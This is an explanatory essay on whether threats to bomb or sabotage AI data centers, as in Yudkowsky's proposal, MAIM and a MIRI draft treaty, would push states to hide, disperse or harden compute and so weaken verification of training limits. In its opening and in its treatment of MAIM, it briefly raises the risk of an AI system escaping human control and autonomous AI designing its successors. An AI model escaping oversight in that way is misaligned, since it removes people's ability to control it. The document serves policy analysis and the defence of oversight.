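# Do threats to attack AI facilities drive states to secrecy and weaken verification?

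## What are strike threats against AI facilities, and what would a limit on training need to see?

A strike threat against AI facilities is a stated or implied threat to disable them by physical attack. Since 2023, several researchers and technology executives have argued that states may need such threats to stop AI training that could end in catastrophe, either because an AI system escapes human control or because one country uses it to dominate the others. The targets would be data centers, the warehouse-like buildings that house AI chips. Any international limit on training would depend on inspectors and intelligence agencies finding these buildings and learning what goes on inside them. Critics say strike threats would push states to hide what inspectors need to see.

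### What a frontier training run needs

To train an AI model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and changes those numbers little by little until the program performs well. Specialists measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. "Compute" means the processing power that does this work, which comes mainly from specialized chips. Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. Frontier training is training at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

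Frontier training takes a great deal of hardware in one place. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the compute behind the most notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, mostly because developers built larger clusters of chips. One site in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a power capacity of 946 megawatts and a capital cost of $35.8 billion as of August 2026, according to Epoch AI's profile *Colossus 2*. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

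Chinese sites in the public record are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. By those figures, the Huawei site draws about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute, so a Chinese cluster of a given capability would be harder to overlook than an American one.

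Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a site needs rows of cooling equipment as well as substations or gas turbines. Much of this equipment stands in the open. Analysts can estimate a building's capacity without entering it by using satellite photographs of the cooling units, construction permits and company statements, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. The same equipment is easy to damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants among the things a rival could attack, and say that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

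Even a large site may be unknown to outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says its public database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. As far as anyone can tell, most of the rest is uncataloged rather than secret, and intelligence agencies presumably know of sites that the database omits.

Frontier training also needs people, though not many. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with a critical core that probably numbers in the hundreds. Bombing buildings would leave most of this expertise intact. But a secret project has to trust all its employees, because any of them could reveal it.

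### Three proposals for force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, brought the idea to a wide public in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The article called for an end to all large training runs, a falling ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a model, and the tracking of every AI chip sold, with no exception for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of such chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky later explained that this meant conventional weapons, not the first use of nuclear ones. Members would be threatening a country that never joined the agreement, and building the cluster would be enough to trigger the threat, whatever the country meant to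 do with it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has a different logic. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper of March 2025 describes a standoff in which rival states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. It needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is already the default condition between the AI superpowers, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They set out a ladder of escalation:

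- espionage
- covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model disappoints
- open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply
- physical attacks on those same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary". MAIM therefore relies mostly on cyber or covert sabotage, with the threat of physical strikes held in reserve. Whether this arrangement would be stable is much disputed.

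Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would be the initial members of its governing council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. That ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute to train.

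Article XII of the draft agreement, "Protective Actions", permits the use of force. Any party may act on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. The draft counts any unauthorized AI development above the training limits as an attempt at superintelligence, whatever its actual purpose. The options include cyber operations, seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". These are a last resort, and except in emergencies the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties undertake not to retaliate. A state that withdraws from the agreement can still be targeted.

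### Enforcing a limit and stopping a rival

These proposals mix threats used to enforce a limit that states have agreed on, or at least published, with threats used to stop a rival from getting ahead.

A threat that enforces a limit on training is a threat to attack states that exceed it. A state knows what the limit is, so it can stay under it and, if inspectors can confirm this, show that nobody has grounds to attack. This gives the state a reason to prove compliance, provided it believes the assurance that a state which complies will not be attacked. The states making the threat are bound by the same limit, so a strike would not clear the way for their own projects.

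When a state threatens strikes to stop a rival's lead, there may be no level of training below which the rival is safe. The threatened state judges for itself how far ahead the rival seems to be and what it might do next. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable. Openness might protect a state by showing that a data center only serves ordinary customers, or it might reveal exactly the progress that provokes an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect openness to reassure rivals more than it provokes them. They argue that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections from one another, and that inspections let each side spare the facilities that worry nobody.

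Before they wrote the treaty, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) drew a similar distinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they separate a coordinated halt backed by monitoring from a "Threat of Sabotage" between rivals. They rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high under mutual sabotage. They also worry that the standoff stays stable only while states can see clearly into each other's projects and can still sabotage them. That would require an odd level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government observe and interfere.

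The distinction is less clear in practice. Yudkowsky's airstrike would enforce a rule against a country that never accepted it, and so would action under Article XII against a non-party. Such a country may see the threat as great powers protecting their position, although it would know which conduct would bring an attack and could choose to join the agreement. The distinction is even less clear between the United States and China, because each would be both the other's enforcer and its main competitor. Article XII lets a single party act on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterward. Since the council decides by consensus, a finding against an American or Chinese strike would seem to need the vote of the country that carried it out.

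### What a limit on training would have to verify

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. To verify a limit on training, they would need to know where the chips are, what they are running, and whether any are unreported.

To locate AI chips, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise tracking them through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. A covert building may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can start counting there. The MIRI draft applies this approach to existing chips. Within 120 days, each party would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into declared facilities,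 the sites a state has reported to the other parties. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, and the two can look much alike from outside. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data center accounts for enough of its chips' working hours that the unexplained hours are too few to hide a forbidden training run. They consider this difficult, and most of the technical tools need years of development, though physical access for inspectors can often substitute for them.

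Undeclared facilities are the hardest part of verification, because inspectors have to establish that none exist. States would rely on whistleblowers and on national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence). The MIRI draft forbids deliberate concealment from such monitoring. It also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but these require consensus on the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil.

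The size of hidden site that inspectors would need to find depends on the training ceiling. Scher and colleagues judge that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 12 days, and Colossus 2 in roughly a quarter of an hour. A cluster that intelligence agencies might well miss could therefore break the draft's ceiling in under two weeks. A ceiling near today's frontier would be much easier to verify, since only a very large hidden site could exceed it in a useful time. Neither ceiling would keep its margin of safety if research continued, because better algorithms have cut the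 compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

Much of the information that would answer these questions and prove compliance could also help an attacker, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For example, the register that lets an inspector count chips also lists the location of every large cluster in the country. The commentary to the MIRI draft treats this as an advantage because "[c]onsolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary," but a government whose clusters might be disabled may see it as a disadvantage.

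### Four ways a threatened state might respond

Concealment means hiding the existence, location or purpose of a facility. A state might build a data center inside an ordinary factory, or disclose the facility but lie about what it does there.

Dispersal divides computing power among several sites so that no single attack destroys all of it. All the sites could still be on the register, but inspectors would have more places to visit. The MIRI draft forbids parties from spreading chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible.

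Hardening a facility means making it more difficult to destroy, by burying it, reinforcing its structures or adding air defenses. A state can harden a facility without concealing it, for example by placing missile batteries around a well-known data center.

Militarization means placing AI facilities under military ownership, command or guard, or moving the work onto military bases. It can change the rules on who may enter a facility even if the chips stay where they are. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities, and their draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites.

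States have reasons besides strike threats to conceal, disperse, harden or militarize their compute. Developers spread out to find electricity, and armies want AI regardless of any threat to data centers. A buried or guarded data center is therefore not by itself evidence that a strike threat drove anyone to secrecy. The central questions are whether the threat of attack makes states more likely to take these steps than they would otherwise be, and whether the steps leave inspectors unable to tell if a limit on training is being kept. As of late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it likely that no large secret state-run AI facilities existed, but they expected that this might change once governments understood what was at stake.

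## Why would a threat of attack make a state hide its facilities?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement. The arms races it studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Its theory is about weapons in general rather than AI, but it shows how fear of attack could lead a state to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide.

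### How inspections can make an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could build new weapons and a watching state that wants to prevent this. In each period the watching state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, which could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or its own arms buildup. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The watching state notices a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher if it has inspectors in the other state.

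Without an agreement, the state that could arm keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. An agreement can stop it only if cheating would cost more than it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is how much more the two states together get from the agreement than they would if it collapsed. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after being caught and punished, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. For any temptation to cheat, there is a minimum τ that keeps the state honest. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

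The need for security limits how much monitoring is safe. If inspections reveal too much, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping its word. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and start to arm. If the value of attacking to one state and the value of arming to the other add up to more than everything the states have to divide, no settlement can satisfy both. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring required is below the maximum safe level.

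In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating was hopeless. Secrecy about arming therefore prevents an agreement only if the watching state also cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm, which is the case that matters for the United States and China.

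The trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors have to look harder, and when other secrets lie nearby, because inspections could expose them. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections put a country at much greater risk if the army owns the relevant sites and the government controls the news than if civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them.

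Frontier training has features of both the easy and the hard cases. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. The clusters are easy to spot, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence agencies. To check a run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details. From these, the monitor could work out how fast the country can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

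Better analysis may not improve verification, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a stream of data can also extract secrets from it, and a state may respond by sharing less. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can narrow the range of possible agreements.

How much inspections raise the risk of a strike depends on what the attacker already knows. Outsiders can already locate a site as large as Colossus 2, so listing its address on a register would add little risk. Listing a small or hidden cluster could add more, because the register might be the only way a rival could find it.

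### Evidence from earlier arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because navies could count one another's battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. It was harder to tell a civilian aircraft factory from a military one, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. The Admiralty opposed inspections because they might show that British stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", and British ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's guarantee against Germany as a result.

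The 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles show that the design of inspections can affect whether states reach an agreement. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

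Of these cases, Iraq's is the closest to a strike threat. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. That office had also been in charge of concealing the weapons programs, so inspectors could not clear Iraq without studying Saddam's personal security. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

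These cases are varied and fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them. They are weaker evidence about threats of bombing, because none of these governments refused inspectors mainly out of fear that an inspected building would become a target. Britain feared looking weak, the Soviet Union feared losing technical secrets, and Saddam feared a coup. The cases show that governments turn away inspections that would leave them vulnerable, but not how much a strike threat adds to their reluctance.

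### When does hiding pay?

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can separate the effects of different threats. Suppose a data center is worth V = 100 to the state that owns it. If the state leaves it in the open, a rival destroys it with probability p. If the state hides it, the rival finds it with probability q and, having found it, destroys it with probability r. Hiding costs c, which covers construction and any lost efficiency.

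An open site has an expected loss of pV. A hidden one has an expected loss of qrV, plus the cost of hiding. The state therefore hides the site if

c < V(p − qr)

Let q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, so that a hidden site has a 40% chance of being destroyed. If an open site has only a 5% chance (p = 0.05), the right side is −35. The state would stay in the open even if hiding cost nothing, because a hidden site is more likely to be destroyed. If p = 0.6, the right side is 20, and the state hides the site if hiding costs less than 20.

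A threat to destroy any facility that becomes too capable, as under MAIM, raises p. It also endangers hidden sites, but only if the rival finds them. Suppose the rival attacks every capable site it knows of, open or hidden, with probability s. The state then hides if c < Vs(1 − q). With q = 0.5, it hides if c is below 10 when s = 0.2, and below 40 when s = 0.8. As long as the search is imperfect, a more believable threat against capability makes hiding more attractive, unless it persuades the state to give up the capability.

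A threat to attack hidden sites raises r but doesn't change p. In the earlier example with p = 0.6, raising r from 0.8 to 1 cuts the most that the state would pay to hide from 20 to 10. The threat can't reduce that amount further, because r can't exceed 1. A state whose open sites face a 60% chance of attack therefore still has some reason to hide them if it has an even chance of escaping detection. To make openness the safer choice even if hiding costs nothing, the attacker has to lower p to qr or below. Better intelligence helps by raising q, but a state that threatens to attack hidden sites usually also has to convince its rival that it will spare open ones.

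### Threats need assurances

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in 1966 why a threat must give its target a way to avoid harm. "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it implies that they won't be shot if they stop. Someone who expects to be shot anyway gains nothing by obeying.

It is hard to make both the threat of attack and the promise of restraint believable. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more convincing make the promise less convincing. For example, placing missiles within range of all a rival's data centers makes a country's threat more believable, but it also makes it easier for the country to destroy those data centers even if the rival complies.

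Pauly gives several reasons why a state might expect punishment after it has complied, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- The threatening state may have other demands. A Chinese government that accepted a limit on training could still fear an attack on its data centers during a war over Taiwan.
- Several states may be making threats, and satisfying one does not restrain the others. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, for instance, any party could still strike alone.
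- Complying may reveal something new. A state that declares a cluster its rivals had missed has admitted to hiding it, and they may wonder what else it has hidden.

Because of this last problem, a threat against concealment can discourage a state from building a secret site, but once the site exists, the same threat may discourage the state from disclosing it. According to Pauly, a state in that position tends to admit only what it believes its rivals already know.

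Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the count, even though few countries are better able to carry them out. Doubts about assurances may explain part of this record, but governments may also save their threats for opponents who were unlikely to give in anyway. An assurance also doesn't have to be perfect. Pauly argues that every concession is a bet, and that states accept a worse bet when the threatened punishment is more severe. For example, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 even though no one had seriously tried to reassure it, but it conceded only in part and moved the program underground.

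*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested some of these ideas in a survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had later demanded more.

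Chinese superiority raised participants' belief that China was a threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief that it would show restraint by about 0.2. A record of keeping agreements raised belief in its restraint by about 0.3 points and made participants about 13% less willing to resist, but had no measurable effect on how threatening they thought China was. These results support the idea that strength makes a state's assurances less credible and that a record of keeping agreements can restore their credibility.

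The survey also gives some support to those who favor threats. Participants were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its strength made the threat more convincing and this outweighed the loss of confidence in its assurance. On average, though, participants thought China only about as likely as not to act, and Cebul and colleagues caution that the balance could reverse if the threat were already convincing. Members of the public may also reason differently from leaders. More importantly for AI, the survey let participants choose between degrees of acceptance and refusal, but gave them no option to pretend to comply.

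Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus find in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* that threats are widely useful, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A state that never expected an attack on its declared data centers would not need a promise that they were safe, but it is hard to imagine a state feeling that secure after a rival has threatened to bomb data centers.

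### Why a state might show its strength or leave it in doubt

A state may want to show off a facility as well as protect it, because a capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study how states weigh the political value of revealing a secret military capability against the risk that rivals will learn to counter it. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the state doubts that its adversary can respond effectively.

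By this reasoning, a country with one irreplaceable cluster that a few missiles could destroy has good reason to keep it secret. A country with several comparable clusters behind strong air defenses might advertise them to persuade its rival that an attack would achieve little. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, writes that such revelations can be used in a crisis to substitute for military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

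A state can also reveal some facts about a facility and hide others. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objects to Green and Long that a navy can show it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's technical details secret. A government could likewise publicize a cluster's size and hide what it was training there. That would help inspectors who count chips, but not those who need to know how the chips are being used.

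Doubt about whether a state is armed can also deter an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks if the small power turns out to be unarmed. Inspectors in the model never make mistakes. If they reveal everything, an unarmed small power is exposed to the opportunist, so it has a strong reason to arm. If it can turn inspectors away, the opportunist can't be sure it is unarmed, which gives it some protection without the expense of weapons.

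Baliga and Sjöström show that for some values of the costs and risks, both powers are better off with this ambiguity, because the small one is less likely to arm. This contradicts the usual view that inspections always make the world safer. But if the small power would not arm even when exposed, the big power does best with full inspections. Ambiguity also leads to serious mistakes when an opportunist attacks a state that turns out to be armed.

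Iraq is a motivating example in this research, but the evidence is disputed. Baliga and Sjöström cite reports that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he feared encouraging enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, reject the common view that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. In both accounts, a state without forbidden weapons feared the consequences of full disclosure. The accounts differ on whether the doubt was useful to Saddam or just a side effect of protecting the regime.

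The argument for ambiguity applies poorly to strikes on data centers. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist attacks a state for being weak, but a state enforcing a limit on training would attack one for being too capable, so doubt about a rival's compute might provoke a strike. Doubt could still deter an attacker that feared hidden systems would survive and retaliate, or that it would destroy the known data centers and miss the most important one. Another part of their model is closer to the AI case. The big power may suspect that the small one is reckless, and it attacks if it sees the disclosure of advanced weapons as a sign of recklessness. A government might similarly hide a powerful AI project because announcing it would make the government's intentions look worse.

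### Compliance, open hardening or concealment

The hide-or-disclose calculation can also include the options of complying with a limit or hardening the facility. Using illustrative figures again, suppose that an open site above the limit still faces a 60% chance of attack and that hiding still costs 10. Complying means giving up training worth 30. Hardening costs 15 and halves the chance that an attack succeeds.

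| Response | Chance of losing the site | Expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| Stay open and above the limit | 60% | 40 |
| Hide | 40% | 50 |
| Harden in the open | 30% | 55 |
| Comply, and trust the assurance | 5% | 66.5 |
| Comply, but doubt the assurance | 30% | 49 |

If the state trusts the assurance, it complies. If it thinks that a compliant site still has a 30% chance of being attacked, it hardens instead. But if its defenses are poor and an attack on a hardened site would succeed 80% of the time, hardening leaves only 37, and a state that doubts the assurance hides. The threat against the open site is equally strong in all three cases, so the state's response depends on how far it trusts the assurance and how well its defenses work.

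The theory therefore predicts compliance when the state believes its conduct determines whether it will be attacked, when it can tolerate giving up the forbidden training, and when a secret site would probably be discovered. Open hardening is more likely if defenses are effective and the state benefits from showing it can survive an attack. Concealment is most likely if the state expects an attack whatever it does, its defenses are weak, and it can easily hide from a rival with poor intelligence. Coe and Vaynman cite an earlier result by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that is more favorable to threats: if a state were certain to detect its rival arming, it could threaten certain punishment, and the rival would not try to arm. This helps explain why threats against very large, visible clusters may work better than threats against small ones.

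The calculation leaves out several things that could change these results. For example, it assumes that an attack destroys the entire value of a site, which rarely happens. If an attack destroyed only half the value of any site it hit, the most the state would pay to hide in the original example with p = 0.6 would fall from 20 to 10. A buried site might lose even less, which would make hiding underground more attractive than it is in the calculation.

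An attacker who fears retaliation will be less willing to strike any site, open or hidden. If both p and r were half as large, the maximum would again be 10. Fear of retaliation would therefore weaken the motive to hide, and might also protect a state that was openly breaking the limit. The calculation treats the attacker's behavior as fixed, but a rival that noticed data centers disappearing from view might become more alarmed and threaten the remaining ones, which would give the state another reason to hide them.

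Governments also face these choices repeatedly, so an attacker that spares compliant states can build the kind of record that made assurances more believable in Cebul and colleagues' survey. One attack on a compliant state could ruin that record. The risk of discovery also tends to grow with time. If each search has an even chance of finding a hidden site, three independent searches will find it 87.5% of the time. With r = 0.8, the chance of losing the site rises from 40% to 70%, and hiding makes sense only if an open site would face an even greater risk over the same period. But the site may not need to stay hidden that long. A cluster small enough to be missed could exceed the MIRI draft's low ceiling in under two weeks, perhaps before anyone had searched for it.

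## Who says strike threats backfire, and what do their defenders reply?

Most of the published argument about strike threats concerns MAIM. Its supporters and critics agree that it can work only if rivals can observe each other's AI programs. They disagree about whether a state that fears sabotage would allow this, and about what states should do instead if it wouldn't.

### What MAIM asks of a threatened state

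Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not expect threats to be stable on their own. They recommended that states communicate clear escalation ladders, so that rivals know which conduct will bring which response and are less likely to mistake a minor cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommended that states build AI infrastructure far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people and so be less likely to escalate, and give one another transparency into data centers, so that rivals could spare harmless ones. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), adds that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

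A state would in effect leave some of its most valuable facilities exposed to its main rival. A government that only wanted to deter an attack might do the opposite. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND writes that concealment, deception, hardening and spare capacity can all persuade an attacker that it would fail. He also notes that placing likely targets near civilians, the reverse of MAIM's advice, can make a threat of retaliation more believable.

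Mueller also lists transparency, or even deliberate vulnerability, as a way for a state to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack out of desperation. But a government's reputation changes slowly, and Mueller thinks reassurance is less promising between the United States and China than with other countries, at least in the near term. Protective measures have drawbacks too, since a state pays for most of them in advance and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected.

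### Can rivals see enough?

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM depends on better monitoring than states are likely to have. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks MAIM could work, but sees four problems with observing a rival's progress.

States can track compute, chips and data centers, but these may be poor proxies for progress toward superintelligence. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed its R1 model for considerably less than American developers were spending on frontier models. R1's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

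AI progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. MAIM requires that a rival have time to notice a dangerous project and disable it, and a sudden breakthrough could leave too little time. Knowing this, each government might attack merely because it suspected the other was close to a breakthrough, or because it expected the other to attack first.

Development is also decentralized. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and a few more in allied European countries. China probably has the easier task, because American labs have weak security while Chinese firms are close to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. Chinese companies give away some of this advantage by publishing their models. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help once development depends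 less on concentrated compute, but Arnold objects that they may come too late.

Finally, espionage could lead to escalation. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the target cannot easily distinguish monitoring from theft. Arnold expects each side to respond with extreme secrecy and counterespionage. China might also release false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. That would destabilize MAIM, but Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that it would be rational, since China would want to prevent sabotage and win the race.

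These problems can cause two kinds of error. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing project. In the example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds. Because a false negative could be so dangerous, a frightened government may act on weak evidence, which makes false positives more common.

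A hypothetical example shows how this affects the owner of an ordinary data center. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers, one of which houses a project to build superintelligence. A rival's analysts have a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous site and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average, they will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the sites they consider attacking will be harmless. The owner of a harmless site then has reason to fear attack whatever it does, and this makes hiding most attractive. But it also has reason to welcome inspections that work. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, only about 17% of the flagged sites would be harmless.

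Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. This is a good answer on proxies, speed and decentralization, which would trouble intelligence agencies even without threats. It is less convincing on secrecy and disinformation, because fear of sabotage is one motive for both. However, Arnold doesn't show how much that fear adds, and a state trying to win the race would want to protect its secrets anyway.

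Poor proxies are also a bigger problem for MAIM than for an agreed limit on training. Inspectors enforcing a FLOP limit mainly need to know about chips and what they are running. A government judging how close its rival is to superintelligence also needs to know about algorithms.

### Would a threatened state give way, harden or hide?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in a RAND commentary in March 2025. They argue that a threatened state has little reason to give in, because halting its AI program would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to an attack, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They also doubt that anyone could tell when a rival's program had become dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls the commentary's point that each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on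 paranoia".

Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent the attack. If so, a project would need to stay hidden only until it succeeded, and a credible threat would make secrecy especially valuable in the last months.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a state might hide data centers underground or spread training across many sites. Even if a project stayed in the open, rivals might be unable to judge how dangerous its AI was. They describe a strategy for resisting Chinese threats in which the United States would commit itself to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to tell how far those projects had advanced.

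Under that strategy, a threat meant to keep AI projects visible would make them less visible. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky and do not firmly recommend it, although they say it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without strong coordination. An option in an essay is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it does show that analysts who imagine their own country as the target can quickly arrive at hardening and secrecy.

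Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about giving in by separating dangerous methods from AI development in general. They would direct threats mainly at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A state could avoid that and continue with safer work, so it would lose much less by complying than by giving up its whole program. This reply is strong if rivals can tell permitted research from forbidden research. They probably can't tell from satellite images, since the same chips could run both, so limiting threats this way makes inspections more important.

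Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardened its AI facilities would spend heavily and slow its own research, even if nobody attacked. They add that a rival that hardened its projects while rejecting transparency and negotiations would confirm its hostile intentions, which other states could use to justify stronger measures. But hardening is an ambiguous signal, because a government might reinforce a data center against terrorists or a country outside the dispute. It would look equally hostile to anyone who treated hardening as proof.

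Defenders of MAIM find the objection about concealment harder to answer, because a state that successfully hides a project sends no signal. Their reply depends on the factual claim that frontier data centers are too large and hot for a state to bury easily.

### Would states consider sabotage anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics are comparing MAIM with a calmer world that isn't available. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust its promise to use the AI only for peaceful purposes. Intelligence agencies spy and military cyber commands prepare attacks even when the stakes are low, so they need little excuse to target foreign AI projects and data centers. If a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models, it might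 prefer a preventive war.

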